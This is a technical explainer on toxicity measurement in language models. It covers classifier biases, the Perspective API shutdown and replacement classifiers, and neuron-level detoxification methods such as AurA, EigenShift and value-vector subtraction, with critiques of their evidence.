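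The newer scores are probably better, but the benchmark's labels still date from 2020. A researcher who uses them to separate toxic from non-toxic prompts will classify some harmless sentences as toxic. The flag for the challenge subset also depends on 2020 scores, so some of its 1,199 prompts might not qualify today.

Comparing old scores with new ones can also mislead. Pozzobon and colleagues rescored the same text from UDDIA, a detoxification method published only months earlier, and its expected maximum toxicity fell from 33.2% to 23.6%. If a researcher had scored a baseline before such a classifier update and an ablated model after it, the ablation could have appeared to reduce toxicity by 29% without having any effect.

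Rescoring the continuations but keeping the old prompt labels is also misleading. Pozzobon and colleagues found that this made models look less toxic than when they rescored both, especially on toxic prompts. This is probably because the old toxic group includes thousands of prompts that the newer version of the classifier scores as non-toxic, and these prompts elicit less toxic text.

HELM had the same problem because it scored each model when the model joined the leaderboard and didn't update the score afterward. Pozzobon and colleagues rescored all 37 models in April 2023, only about six months after HELM launched. The toxic fraction changed for 13 models, and 24 models changed rank. OpenAI's text-curie-001 rose from 35th place to 23rd, while the least toxic models mostly kept their positions.

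### Biases that can mislead a search

Early toxicity classifiers often treated the name of a minority group as a sign of abuse, because such names appeared so often in abusive comments. A presentation by Jigsaw describes a naively trained model that scored the sentence "The Gay and Lesbian Film Festival starts today" at 0.82. Jigsaw published findings about this bias and held a public competition to reduce it. But according to Hartmann and colleagues, later studies found that Perspective API still flagged too much LGBTQIA+ content, African American English and reclaimed slurs.

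VentureBeat, in *Jigsaw's AI-powered toxic language detector is now processing 500 million requests daily*, reported on a test of Perspective API by researchers from Oxford, the Alan Turing Institute and two other universities. The API correctly classified fewer than one in five statements that denounced hate speech while quoting or referring to it. It also missed about a third of the hate speech that contained a slur.

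Hate speech without slurs or swearwords is even harder for a classifier to detect, because recognising it often takes background knowledge. Hartmann and colleagues conclude that Perspective API systematically missed implicit hate. Coverage of languages other than English was also uneven. Hartmann and colleagues cite a study in which an abusive Hindi word scored 0.10 and the same insult in English scored 0.97.

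These biases affect which components a search finds. Neurons that promote swearwords or the names of minority groups will strongly affect the toxicity score, whether or not the model uses the words with hostility, while a component that helps the model write politely worded contempt will barely change it. An ablation that replaced slurs with politely worded racism might appear to have removed the toxicity completely.

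Using several datasets doesn't necessarily remove the problem, because many of them come from Jigsaw. Lee and colleagues trained their probe on Jigsaw's labelled comments and graded the results with Jigsaw's classifier. Suau and colleagues wanted to keep the classifier's training data separate from the sentences they used to find neurons, but their classifier was trained on Jigsaw's competition data for 2018, 2019 and 2020, and their sentences came from the 2018 data. The probe, the neurons and the classifier may all reflect the same annotators' idea of toxicity. If those annotators tended to mark any swearing as toxic, the search and the test would both favour neurons linked to swearing.

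### The end of Perspective API

Perspective API shuts down on 31 December 2026. Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* explains that there is less demand for a standalone tool and that the company won't help users move to another service. After that date, nobody will be able to reproduce a Perspective API score by resubmitting the text.

Hartmann and colleagues have released an archive of Perspective API scores that would otherwise be lost. Between May and August 2026 they submitted about 6.2 million texts from 77 datasets and obtained scores for 5,897,618 of them. Most of the failures were in languages that the API doesn't support. For each text, the archive gives the time of the query and six scores, including toxicity, insult and threat. It doesn't include the texts, which users have to get from the original datasets.

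Researchers can't use the archive to score a new experiment, because an ablated model generates text that the archive doesn't contain. The archive is more useful for checking a replacement for Perspective API, since researchers can run another classifier on the archived texts and compare the two sets of scores. Hartmann and colleagues recommend using the archive only as a fixed reference for comparison with older results, which makes sense given the biases it preserves.

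### Replacements

#### Detoxify

Detoxify is the most widely used open alternative. Anyone can download it and keep the same version indefinitely, which solves the problem of silent updates. But its training data came from three Jigsaw competitions, so its definition of toxicity is much the same as Perspective API's. Its documentation warns that it is likely to rate swearing as toxic "regardless of the tone or the intent of the author". It covers seven languages, compared with Perspective API's 18.

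#### A RoBERTa classifier

Suau and colleagues replaced Perspective API before the closure because they wanted results that others could reproduce. They compared seven public classifiers with it and chose one based on the language model RoBERTa, which is separate from Detoxify. To measure agreement they used Cohen's kappa, which corrects for the agreement that two classifiers would reach by chance:

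κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 0 means no more agreement than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement. The RoBERTa classifier had a kappa of 0.66. It flagged 41.2% of the texts as toxic, while Perspective API flagged 55.7%.

A kappa of 0.66 implies that the two classifiers agreed on about 83% of the texts, given a chance agreement of about 0.49 (0.557 × 0.412 + 0.443 × 0.588). Perspective API alone flagged about 16% of the texts, and the RoBERTa classifier alone flagged about 1%. Most of the disagreement could therefore come from the classifiers' thresholds, and lowering the RoBERTa classifier's threshold might remove much of it.

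The other six classifiers had kappas between 0.01 and 0.47 and flagged between 6% and 88% of the texts. This doesn't make them bad classifiers, because they were trained on other datasets, several of which cover hate speech, a narrower category than toxicity. The RoBERTa classifier was trained on Jigsaw's data, so its high kappa shows that it is a good substitute for Perspective API but doesn't show that either one scores toxicity correctly.

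Suau and colleagues also had people check their results. They generated continuations of 100 prompts with both the original model and the version in which they had dampened neurons, and five annotators compared each pair. On average across seven models, the annotators judged the dampened model's continuation less toxic in 35% of cases and the original's less toxic in 14%, and saw no difference in the rest. They also judged the dampened model's text less coherent more than twice as often as they judged it more coherent.

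The ratings support the classifier for most of the models. But for GPT-2 XL, the annotators preferred the dampened version in 28% of cases and the original in 23%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The classifier's toxicity probability had clearly fallen, from 0.382 to 0.289. The paper marks the human result as statistically significant, but the test only checks whether the three possible answers were equally common, and "no difference" was by far the most common. A hundred pairs may be too few to detect a modest improvement.

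#### Language models as judges

A researcher can also have a language model classify texts using a definition of toxicity suited to the study. If the researcher includes the prompt along with the continuation, the model might classify "belong in a zoo" as an insult in one context and not in another.

Llama Guard and ShieldGemma, two open models for detecting harmful text, take their definition of harm from a prompt. This makes them flexible, but Hartmann and colleagues point out that a small change in the instructions can change the results. Researchers rarely track versions of these prompts more carefully than Jigsaw tracked versions of its models. OpenAI's moderation service has the same weakness as Perspective API, since the model behind its "latest" label can change.

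Automated judges can also be used earlier, to select candidate neurons. In *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?*, Yang, Sondej and colleagues (2024) used OpenAI's GPT-4o to decide which words were toxic, and counted a value vector as toxic if any of its top ten words were. A mistake by the judge at this stage changes the list of candidate neurons, and improving the final scoring won't correct it.

### Two baselines for GPT-2 medium

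Two studies of GPT-2 medium show how much the classifier matters. Lee and colleagues scored the model on the challenge subset with Perspective API, and Yang and colleagues used Detoxify. Both groups also tested the model after subtracting a toxic direction from the last layer, and after preference training.

| GPT-2 medium | Perspective API | Detoxify |
|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 0.453 | 0.545 |
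| Toxic direction subtracted | 0.245 | 0.310 |
| After preference training | 0.208 | 0.210 |

The two studies appear to use the same unmodified model. Lee and colleagues report a perplexity of 21.7, whose natural logarithm is 3.08, and Yang and colleagues report a log perplexity of 3.08. Both studies also report 0.193 for the overlap between the model's output and real Wikipedia text, a second measure of language quality. Andrew Lee co-wrote both studies, so they may well share some code.

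The classifier is the most obvious reason for the gap between 0.453 and 0.545, but it may not be the only one. Yang and colleagues took the most probable token at every step. Lee and colleagues define their toxicity metric without specifying how the model chose its tokens, and if they sampled at random, the two classifiers scored different texts. The scores would also differ if only one study had included the prompts in the scored text, because so many prompts in the challenge subset are toxic. Scoring one set of continuations with both classifiers would show whether the classifier explains the whole gap.

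The gap between the two classifiers' scores almost disappears after preference training, so no fixed correction converts one classifier's scores into the other's. Preference training reduced the Perspective API score by 54% and the Detoxify score by 61%. Yang and colleagues repeated the training themselves, which could account for some of that difference. Another possible explanation is that the classifiers agree about harmless text but differ on swearing, which is much rarer after the training.

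Comparing a result from one study with the baseline from the other would misstate the reduction in toxicity. Subtracting the toxic direction lowered the score by 43% from Yang and colleagues' own baseline, but the same result would be only 32% below Lee and colleagues' baseline of 0.453.

### A scoring protocol

The following steps won't make a classifier unbiased, but they make its errors easier to find.

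1. Fix the version. The researcher downloads a classifier with open weights, records the exact release and uses it for both the baseline and the modified model. The record should include the threshold, the method for choosing tokens, the length of the continuations and whether the scored text includes the prompt. For a language model used as a judge, Hartmann and colleagues want researchers to disclose the settings and the full instructions. If only a hosted service will do, the researcher can submit the same few hundred control texts with every batch. When their scores change, all the earlier results need rescoring, as Pozzobon and colleagues recommend for leaderboards.

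2. Publish the continuations and their raw scores. Other researchers can then try a different threshold, calculate a different metric or rescore the text with a better classifier. Pozzobon and colleagues could only do their study because earlier researchers had released or shared their models' output.

3. Use two classifiers that learned from different data. Detoxify and the RoBERTa classifier are a poor pair, since both learned from Jigsaw's comments. Combining one of them with a classifier from another source is a better test. Suppose that ablating 20 neurons lowers the Detoxify score from 0.50 to 0.30 but hardly changes the score from a hate speech classifier. The neurons may be responsible for swearing and have little to do with hostility towards groups. That would be a useful finding, and Detoxify alone wouldn't have revealed it.

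4. Ask people to rate a sample. The raters should see continuations from the original and modified models in random order, without knowing which is which. If they agree with the classifier on 80% of 100 texts, the margin of error is about 8 percentage points, and with 400 texts it is about 4. It is worth adding some texts on which the two classifiers disagree, but the researcher should report these separately, because they are harder than average. The choice of raters matters too. Kumar, Kelley and colleagues, in *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives*, surveyed 17,280 people and found that LGBTQ+ people, young adults and people who had experienced harassment were more likely to call a random comment toxic. The researcher should therefore describe the raters and publish their individual ratings, since a majority vote would hide this kind of disagreement.

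## Finding neurons that respond to toxic text

The search can start with neurons that become more active when the model reads toxic text. Finding them requires only a contrast set. In *Self-conditioning Pre-Trained Language Models*, Suau, Zappella and Apostoloff (2021) developed the method for concepts in general, such as birds or frustration, and called the neurons it finds expert units. In *Whispering Experts*, Suau and colleagues applied it to toxicity and introduced AurA, which damps each neuron according to how well it distinguishes toxic from non-toxic text.

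### Ranking neurons with AUROC

The researcher runs the model on every sentence in the contrast set and records each neuron's activation at each token. Sentences differ in length, so the researcher keeps only each neuron's highest activation in each sentence. The highest activation is a suitable measure for toxicity because a single slur can make a long sentence toxic. The activations below are invented examples for one neuron.

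| Sentence | Toxic? | Activation at each token | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | −0.4, 0.2, 2.6, 0.1 | 2.6 |
| B | Yes | 0.3, 1.2, −0.1 | 1.2 |
| C | No | 0.0, 3.0, 0.5, −0.2 | 3.0 |
| D | No | 1.9, 0.4, 0.7 | 1.9 |
| E | No | −0.6, 1.1, 0.2, 0.3 | 1.1 |
| F | No | 0.5, −0.3, 0.1 | 0.5 |
| G | No | −0.2, 0.3, 0.0, 0.1 | 0.3 |

We can treat the neuron as a toxicity classifier that scores each sentence by the neuron's maximum activation. To measure how well it classifies, we compare every toxic sentence with every non-toxic one, which makes ten pairs. Sentence A has a higher maximum than D, E, F and G, and sentence B has a higher maximum than E, F and G. The toxic sentence has the higher maximum in seven of the ten pairs, so we rate the neuron 0.7.

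This share of pairs equals the area under the ROC curve, or AUROC, the same measure as the AUC of 0.97 for Perspective API. The curve plots the share of toxic sentences that the neuron correctly flags against the share of non-toxic sentences that it wrongly flags, for every possible threshold. At a threshold of 2, for example, the neuron flags one of the two toxic sentences and one of the five non-toxic ones. A neuron that is no better than guessing has an AUROC of about 0.5, and a perfect one has an AUROC of 1. A value below 0.5 means the neuron tends to be less active on toxic text.

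Suau, Zappella and Apostoloff had ranked neurons by average precision, whose chance level depends on the share of sentences that are toxic. In *Whispering Experts*, a fifth of the 2,500 Jigsaw comments were toxic, so the chance level would be about 0.2. AUROC scores are easier to interpret because their chance level is always 0.5.

With 2,500 comments, a neuron that has nothing to do with toxicity will have an AUROC between about 0.47 and 0.53 in 95% of cases. MPT-7B, one of the models Suau and colleagues tested, had 655,360 candidates, and the highest AUROC among that many unrelated neurons would probably be only about 0.57. The strongest neurons in their models reached roughly 0.85 to 0.90, which is too high to be due to chance. Such a neuron might still respond to something else that is more common in toxic comments, as the football neuron did in the earlier example.

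Using the maximum also makes the ranking sensitive to comment length, since a longer comment gives every neuron more chances to reach a high value. If the non-toxic comments are longer, most neurons will appear less active on toxic text. *Controlling Language and Diffusion Models by Transporting Activations* (2024) reports that averaging over tokens was more robust for its own method of altering activations. But in a long comment, averaging can obscure a neuron's response to a single slur.

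The 655,360 candidates include more than neurons in the usual sense. Each of the 32 MLP blocks in MPT-7B has 16,384 neurons, and Suau and colleagues also included the 4,096 numbers that each block adds to the residual stream. Damping one of those numbers weakens the contributions of many neurons at once, so a high rank for it is less informative about where the toxicity signal comes from. The search left out the attention layers.

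### From detecting a concept to producing it

The ranking only measures how neurons respond to text that the model reads. The argument that the same neurons affect what it writes starts from the fact that a language model reads its own output. Text about football usually continues to be about football, so a model that has to predict the next word benefits from detecting the topic. Suau, Zappella and Apostoloff put this in terms of probabilities:

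p(text | concept) ∝ p(concept | text) × p(text)

The last factor is higher for fluent text, and the one before it is higher for text that contains the concept. Earlier methods such as PPLM used an external classifier to estimate the probability of the concept. Suau, Zappella and Apostoloff hypothesised that the model already contains such a classifier, made up of its expert units.

To test this, they fixed the top-ranked units at their average values for sentences containing the concept. For the concept of birds, they gave GPT-2 large the prompt "Once upon a time". The model wrote about an invasion of house sparrows when 60 of its 414,720 units were fixed, but mostly repeated the word "bird" when 200 were. Fixing three units was enough to steer GPT-2 medium toward some concepts.

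These experiments suggest that activating expert units can be enough to produce a concept, but locating the source of toxicity also requires knowing what the model does without those units. The 2021 paper mentioned that setting the units to zero had failed to remove concepts, but it gave no measurements. Suau and colleagues later studied the same question for toxicity.

### Zeroing, fixed damping and AurA

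They compared three interventions. The first set the top-ranked units to zero. In MPT-7B, this reduced toxicity slightly when they chose few units, but zeroing more than about 2,000 raised both perplexity and toxicity.

The second method was to multiply the activations of the top-ranked units by a fixed factor. Halving them worked best in MPT-7B, and this could be done to about 4,000 units without much damage to the model. At the best setting, toxicity fell by a factor of 2.3 and perplexity rose by 0.92. But the researcher has to search for both the factor and the number of units, and the best values differ between models.

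AurA avoids this search by calculating a separate damping factor for every unit with an AUROC above 0.5:

α = 1 − 2 × (AUROC − 0.5)

A unit with an AUROC of 0.7 gets a factor of 0.6, so it keeps 60% of its activation. A unit at 0.9 keeps 20%, and one at 0.51 keeps 98%. AurA leaves units at or below 0.5 unchanged. It applies the factor just before the non-linear function, so a neuron's final activation shrinks by a slightly different proportion. In GPT-2, for example, a factor of 0.6 reduces an input of 3 to 1.8, and the activation falls to about 58% of its original value. The factors can be built into the model's weights, so the altered model takes no more computation to run than the original.

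The gradual scale matters because so many units are only just above 0.5. When Suau and colleagues zeroed all these units in MPT-7B, perplexity rose from 5.98 to more than 1,000, and fixed damping caused a similar collapse. AurA altered the same units but raised perplexity by only 0.34.

### Results on seven models

The table gives toxicity probabilities, as measured by the RoBERTa classifier, with perplexity on Wikipedia in brackets.

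| Model | Unmodified | Zeroing | AurA |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 0.382 (29.07) | 0.348 (28.90) | 0.289 (28.11) |
| Falcon-7B | 0.382 (9.00) | 0.346 (8.99) | 0.180 (9.52) |
| Falcon-40B | 0.395 (7.39) | 0.389 (7.38) | 0.243 (7.63) |
| MPT-7B | 0.333 (5.98) | 0.290 (6.04) | 0.187 (6.32) |
| MPT-30B | 0.392 (5.72) | 0.341 (5.78) | 0.240 (5.98) |
| Llama 2 7B | 0.379 (5.98) | 0.131 (7.92) | 0.218 (7.96) |
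| Mistral-7B | 0.380 (6.24) | 0.103 (6.78) | 0.173 (6.96) |

AurA roughly halved toxicity in Mistral-7B and Falcon-7B. Zeroing did better than AurA in Mistral-7B and Llama 2 but barely worked in the Falcon and MPT models. The comparison also favored zeroing, because Suau and colleagues didn't tune AurA, but for zeroing they picked the number of units that gave the lowest toxicity in each model while keeping the rise in perplexity below 2.

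Suau and colleagues point out that Mistral has a different type of MLP block, which Llama 2 shares, but don't settle on an explanation. In these blocks, each neuron's activation is the product of two numbers, and both were among the candidates. Zeroing either number switches the neuron off. If both have a damping factor of 0.6, the neuron keeps about 36% of its activation, so AurA may dampen neurons in these models more than its formula suggests.

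Perplexity did not reflect all of the damage. In Falcon-7B it rose by only 0.52, but the share of trivia questions the model answered correctly fell from 38.2% to 22.7%. Part of this fall came from strict marking, which counted correct answers as wrong if they were longer than expected. When Suau and colleagues allowed for this, the drop was about 9 percentage points instead of 15.5.

AurA also doubled MPT-7B's perplexity on toxic comments, from about 197 to 398. The altered model therefore assigns such comments much lower probability, as we would expect if the damped units help to produce them. But Wikipedia articles are a poor comparison, because they differ from online comments in more than toxicity. AurA interferes most with text that activates the damped units, so it might also make the harmless words in a heated comment harder to predict. Perplexity on non-toxic comments from the same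 source would be a better control.

*Controlling Language and Diffusion Models by Transporting Activations* reports that AurA also reduced the share of toxic continuations in newer models, by a factor of 2.0 in Gemma 2 2B and 3.1 in Llama 3 8B. In the same tests, shifting activations by the difference between their averages on toxic and non-toxic text reduced it by factors of 7.7 and 4.2. That method doesn't select units by how well they detect toxicity, so a larger reduction doesn't necessarily mean that a method has located the source of toxicity more precisely.

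#### Dependence on the contrast set

AurA can only find units that respond to the kind of toxicity in its contrast set. When Suau and colleagues told a chat version of Falcon-7B not to say anything nice, AurA lowered the model's toxicity probability from 0.684 to 0.272. When they asked it to write like a combative, unethical and foolish person, the probability fell only from 0.767 to 0.697. They suggest that the Jigsaw comments in the contrast set don't cover ideas such as "unethical" and "foolish".

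The factors may not transfer to other kinds of input either. *SGM* (Wang, MaungMaung and Echizen, 2025) applied the method to LLaVA, a model that takes both images and text. Factors calculated from text alone and factors calculated from image-text pairs each reduced the rate of harmful replies to 6%. But with the text-only factors, 161 of 313 replies were shorter than 50 tokens, compared with 3 with the image-text factors. Shorter replies could account for some of the apparent improvement.

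### Detection versus generation

In *On the Pitfalls of Analyzing Individual Neurons in Language Models*, Antverg and Belinkov (2021) criticise research on single neurons for focusing on the information neurons encode instead of the information the model uses. In *Redefining Experts*, Shaik, Mazhar and colleagues (2025) make a similar criticism of work on toxicity. They argue that methods like AurA suppress neurons that detect toxicity along with those that generate it, and that this damages the model's understanding of language.

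Their second criticism is that individual neurons are poor detectors. They tested four models on Jigsaw comments and report a mean AUROC of 54.7% for neurons and 63.3% for whole layers. On Chinese social media posts, the figures were 56.9% and 61.0%.

A low average doesn't undermine AurA much, because AurA damps the strongest neurons heavily and barely changes those near 0.5. It is also unclear which neurons the average covers, and it may include only those with an AUROC above 0.5. In BERT, one of the four models, only 11.1% of neurons were above 0.5, and only 3.7% were above 0.55. Even if all of that 3.7% had an AUROC of 1, the mean over all neurons couldn't exceed about 52%, but the paper gives 54.4%.

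The comparison with layers also probably underestimates how much information a layer contains. Shaik and colleagues scored a layer by sorting its activations into two clusters without using the toxicity labels, then checking how well the clusters matched the labels. Lee and colleagues' trained probe, by contrast, classified 94% of comments correctly. The 63.3% figure is therefore not a fair measure of a layer, and it doesn't show that the best neurons are weak.

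Shaik and colleagues are right, however, that 0.5 is too low a threshold for calling a neuron a toxicity expert. Many neurons score just above it by chance, so a researcher who wants a list of likely sources should set a stricter cut-off. AurA succeeds at reducing toxicity, but some of the neurons it damps may be unrelated to toxicity.

### EigenShift

Shaik and colleagues propose an alternative called EigenShift, which leaves the neurons alone and changes the matrix that turns the model's final vector into word scores. A standard technique, singular value decomposition, splits this matrix into separate directions:

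scores = σ₁(v₁ · h)u₁ + σ₂(v₂ · h)u₂ + …

Here h is the final vector, and vᵢ · h measures how far it points in direction vᵢ. The vector uᵢ lists how much that direction raises or lowers each word's score, and σᵢ sets the strength of the effect. If σᵢ is 10, vᵢ · h is 0.5 and the entry for some insult in uᵢ is 0.1, the direction adds 0.5 to the insult's score. Halving σᵢ reduces this to 0.25, and the insult's weight relative to words that the direction doesn't affect falls by about 22%.

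To choose the directions, Shaik and colleagues let the model continue prompts from RealToxicityPrompts and used a classifier to identify the toxic tokens. They took the final vectors from which the model had predicted those tokens, and compared them with vectors from non-toxic text:

Δᵢ = average of vᵢ · h before toxic tokens − average of vᵢ · h in non-toxic text

EigenShift weakens or removes the directions with the largest Δᵢ. It measures the model's state just before the model writes a toxic word, which is closer to the moment of generation than AurA's ranking. But Δᵢ is a difference in averages, so it still shows only a correlation. *Do Prompts Guarantee Safety?* (Singh, Xu and colleagues, 2026) criticizes both methods for this, arguing that the directions they find may predict toxicity without causing it.

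The ranking also depends on an arbitrary choice of sign, because reversing both vᵢ and uᵢ leaves the matrix unchanged but reverses the sign of Δᵢ. This could move a direction from the top of the ranking to the bottom. Ranking by the absolute value of Δᵢ would avoid the problem.

Shaik and colleagues ran all the tests below, including those of AurA, which they reimplemented. Toxicity is a percentage, with perplexity in brackets. The percentages are much lower than the toxicity probabilities above, probably because they are calculated over individual continuations instead of prompts.

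| Model | Unmodified | AurA | EigenShift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 11.13 (6.23) | 3.59 (19.30) | 4.71 (9.84) |
| Mistral-7B | 9.89 (6.26) | 6.75 (8.26) | 4.65 (9.89) |
| Falcon-7B | 9.74 (8.99) | 2.91 (10.29) | 3.24 (9.33) |
| MPT-7B | 11.13 (6.80) | 2.83 (7.66) | 2.33 (6.90) |
| GPT-2 XL | 8.80 (22.14) | 8.10 (20.64) | 8.01 (21.97) |

EigenShift clearly beats AurA only in MPT-7B, where both toxicity and perplexity are lower. In Llama 2 and Falcon-7B, it keeps perplexity lower but leaves slightly more toxicity, while in Mistral-7B it leaves less toxicity but raises perplexity more. Neither method achieves much in GPT-2 XL. The Llama 2 comparison is also doubtful, because AurA raised perplexity to 19.30 here but only to 7.96 in the original study. In a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, EigenShift cut toxicity from 11.2% to 5.5%, and perplexity rose only from 4.49 to 4.70.

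The Llama 2 result required removing 1,024 of the 4,096 directions, and removing a quarter of them is not very precise. Removing 410 directions lowered toxicity only from 11.13% to 9.21%, and weakening just five of them by 10% lowered it to 9.28%. Such a small change is unlikely to have done almost as much as removing 410 directions. More plausibly, the unmodified model's score of 11.13% came from a run that happened to be more toxic, or from slightly different settings. If the true starting point was about 9.3%, removing 1,024 directions still halved toxicity. But Shaik and colleagues report no test with 1,024 random directions, so some of this reduction could be a side effect of the damage that raised perplexity by 58%.

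EigenShift changes only the output matrix, so every activation stays the same when the model reads a given text. In that sense it preserves the model's ability to detect toxicity, but this doesn't show that detection and generation use separate parts of the model. EigenShift also doesn't identify which neurons or attention heads push the final vector in a toxic direction.

### What the random control shows

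As a control, Suau and colleagues halved the activations of randomly chosen units in MPT-7B in five separate runs. Perplexity rose, but toxicity hardly changed. Halving the activations of the same number of top-ranked units reduced toxicity substantially.

The top-ranked units behaved differently from the random ones, which is good evidence that the ranking isn't mostly noise. The rise in perplexity also shows that the random units affected the output, so the control didn't just test idle units.

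However, the control covers only fixed damping in one model. AurA damps far more units and gives each a different factor. A closer control would shuffle AurA's factors among the units in each layer, so that the amount of damping stays the same but no longer depends on AUROC. Another useful control would damp the units that best detect informal or angry text that isn't toxic. If this reduced toxicity just as much, the original units might not be specific to toxicity.

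The random-unit control is less useful for telling whether a unit detects toxic text or helps generate it. Damping a unit that only detects hostility could still reduce toxicity indirectly, because later layers would no longer receive that signal. Damping random units wouldn't have this effect, so the experiment would give the same result whether the top-ranked units promote toxic words themselves or pass information to other units that do.

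Some evidence suggests that the units do more than recognise a hostile prompt. In Falcon-7B, AurA worked better on non-toxic prompts than on toxic ones, whereas damping units that only recognised hostile prompts should help most when the prompt is toxic. The toxicity probability exaggerates this difference, but when we set it equal to 1 − (1 − q)²⁵ to estimate q, the rate per continuation, q still fell by a factor of about 3.7 on non-toxic prompts and only 1.8 on toxic ones. The units might still act as detectors during generation, responding to a mild insult that the model has just written and making a worse one more likely.

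A researcher could test this by damping the units in two separate experiments, one on every prompt token except the last, and the other from the last prompt token onwards, where the model starts generating text. If the first intervention accounts for most of the reduction in toxicity, the units matter mainly because of their role in processing the prompt. If the second does, they matter during generation, and their value vectors can help show whether they promote toxic words directly.

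## Finding neurons that promote toxic words

Ranking neurons by AUROC identifies those that become active on toxic text. Lee and colleagues started instead with the value vector, the part of a neuron that affects the output. Value vectors don't change with the prompt, so the researchers could compare all 98,304 in GPT-2 medium before running any eliciting prompts. They later used the prompts to find which candidates are active when the model writes toxic text.

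### Ranking value vectors against a probe

Lee and colleagues used the weights of their toxicity probe, w, as the standard for a toxic vector. They compared every value vector v with it by cosine similarity:

cos(v, w) = (v · w) / (|v| × |w|)

The result is 1 if the two vectors point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite. Lee and colleagues kept the 128 value vectors with the highest similarity. Other cut-offs gave similar results.

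The ranking alone doesn't show that these neurons have anything to do with toxicity, because any set of vectors this large has a top 128. Cosine similarities between random vectors of 1,024 numbers average about 0, with a standard deviation of about 0.03. Among 98,304 random vectors, the top 128 would all exceed about 0.09, and the highest would be near 0.14. Anyone repeating the search should compare the actual similarities with these figures.

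The words that the vectors promote are better evidence. The top words for neuron 770 in layer 19, one of the most toxic by this measure, are several obscenities, "garbage" and "trash". A neuron in layer 12 promotes "delusional", "hypocritical" and "arrogant", one in layer 18 promotes "whining" and "smug", and another in layer 19 promotes sexual vocabulary. Random vectors would hardly ever produce lists like these.

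But these are the clearest examples. In GPT-2 medium, Yang and colleagues found only 59 toxic-aligned value vectors with at least one toxic word in their top ten. If Lee and colleagues' list of 128 contains about as many, more than half of its vectors have no toxic word in their top ten. Some of these may promote toxic words less strongly, and others may be on the list by chance.

Cosine similarity also doesn't depend on a vector's length, so a value vector of length 2 with a similarity of 0.5 ranks above one of length 4 with a similarity of 0.3. But the longer vector has more effect, because it adds 1.2 to the toxic direction for each unit of activation, while the shorter one adds only 1.0.

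### Reducing 128 vectors to a few directions

Many of the 128 vectors overlap, since several promote the same swearwords. To find what they have in common, Lee and colleagues stacked them into a matrix and applied singular value decomposition, the technique that EigenShift applies to the output matrix. It finds the unit vector u that maximizes the sum of (vᵢ · u)² over all 128 vectors vᵢ, then the next best direction at right angles to the first, and so on.

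The first direction promotes swearwords and insults, and the next two promote sexual vocabulary. The third mostly promotes words about women's bodies, which Lee and colleagues attribute to the dataset and the model. Yang and colleagues repeated the analysis with their own probe and also found swearwords in the first direction and sexual terms in the third, but their second direction promotes milder insults. The first direction therefore looks more dependable than the second.

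Having several directions makes it harder to decide which neurons are toxic. Yang and colleagues found that 74.7% of value vectors align positively with at least one of the three directions and negatively with another. They took this as a reason to use a single probe instead.

But 74.7% is almost exactly what we would expect by chance. If a vector is equally likely to align positively or negatively with each direction, the three signs will conflict 75% of the time. Most value vectors in the model probably have little to do with toxicity, so their signs are close to random. The result is a good reason not to sort every neuron into toxic and anti-toxic groups, but it doesn't show that the strongest candidates are inconsistent.

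### How one neuron changes a word's probability

Looking for neurons that promote toxic words makes sense only if the model chooses words mainly by promoting them, rather than by suppressing the alternatives. Geva and colleagues tested this in a GPT-2 model with the same dimensions as GPT-2 medium, using the ten neurons with the largest contributions in each layer. When a word rose to the top of the model's predictions and stayed there, the strongest of the ten raised its score by 8.5 on average. When a word lost first place, the average effect of the ten on its score was only 0.1, so words seem to lose first place mainly because other words overtake them.

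As an invented example of how this works for one neuron, suppose a model has to complete "You are such a piece of" and can choose only "work", "trash" or "art". Without the neuron, the three words have scores of 2.0, 1.0 and 0.5. The model takes the exponential of each score, which gives weights of 7.39, 2.72 and 1.65, and divides each weight by the total of 11.76. The probability of "trash" is 2.72 / 11.76, or about 23%.

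The neuron's value vector has a dot product of 0.8 with the stored vector for "trash", −0.1 with "work" and −0.2 with "art". At an activation of 2, it adds 1.6 to the score for "trash" and subtracts 0.2 from "work" and 0.4 from "art". The new scores are 2.6, 1.8 and 0.1, and the probability of "trash" rises to 65%.

| Activation | "trash" | "work" | "art" |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.1 | 21.5% | 64.0% | 14.4% |
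| 0 | 23.1% | 62.9% | 14.0% |
| 0.5 | 32.2% | 55.9% | 11.9% |
| 2 | 65.3% | 29.3% | 5.4% |

The value vector is the same in every row, so the neuron's ability to promote "trash" does not change. But if the activation falls from 2 to 0.5, the model's top choice changes from "trash" to "work".

### What the eliciting prompts add

Lee and colleagues used the 295 swearword prompts to find where in the network the swearword's probability rises. They applied the logit lens twice in each layer, after the attention heads and after the MLP block, and averaged the probability over the prompts. An increase between the two readings in a layer comes from its MLP block, while an increase between one layer's second reading and the next layer's first comes from the next layer's attention heads.

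The largest increases all came from MLP blocks, which supports searching among their neurons. But each block has 4,096 neurons, and the curve shows only their combined effect. An attention head could also matter without directly raising the swearword's probability. If the head copied information from an earlier token and a neuron then used it to promote the swearword, the increase would still appear at the MLP block.

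To see which candidates are active, Lee and colleagues had the model generate 20 tokens after each of the 1,199 challenge prompts and averaged each neuron's activation. They report results for five of the top toxic neurons. Yang and colleagues did the same for the 100 neurons most aligned with their probe and found that most had slightly negative average activations, which means that on average these neurons very weakly suppress the words that their value vectors promote.

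This doesn't necessarily rule them out, because an average over 20 tokens can hide a brief spike. Suppose a neuron's activation is −0.1 at 19 tokens and 1.5 at the one just before an insult. Its average is −0.02, but it strongly promotes the insult. Measuring activations just before toxic words, as EigenShift does with the final vector, would separate such neurons from those that are always inactive.

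### Subtracting a vector from the last layer

Lee and colleagues then tested three of their vectors by subtracting a multiple of each from the residual stream at the last layer. They chose each multiple so that perplexity was close to the preference-trained model's, which makes the toxicity scores easier to compare.

| Change to GPT-2 medium | Toxicity score | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.453 | 21.7 |
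| Subtract neuron 770's value vector | 0.305 | 23.30 |
| Subtract the first shared direction | 0.268 | 23.48 |
| Subtract the probe direction | 0.245 | 23.56 |
| Preference training | 0.208 | 23.34 |

Subtracting one value vector lowered the toxicity score by a third. The model then continued "You are such a piece of" with "work" and a remark about having worked on something for a while. The swearword it had originally produced was still the second most likely next word.

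These results depend on the scale. When Yang and colleagues subtracted their own probe direction, raising the scale from 30 to 40 lowered the Detoxify score from 0.310 to 0.250 but raised perplexity from about 24 to 28. A researcher who chose scales without matching perplexity could make almost any of the vectors look best.

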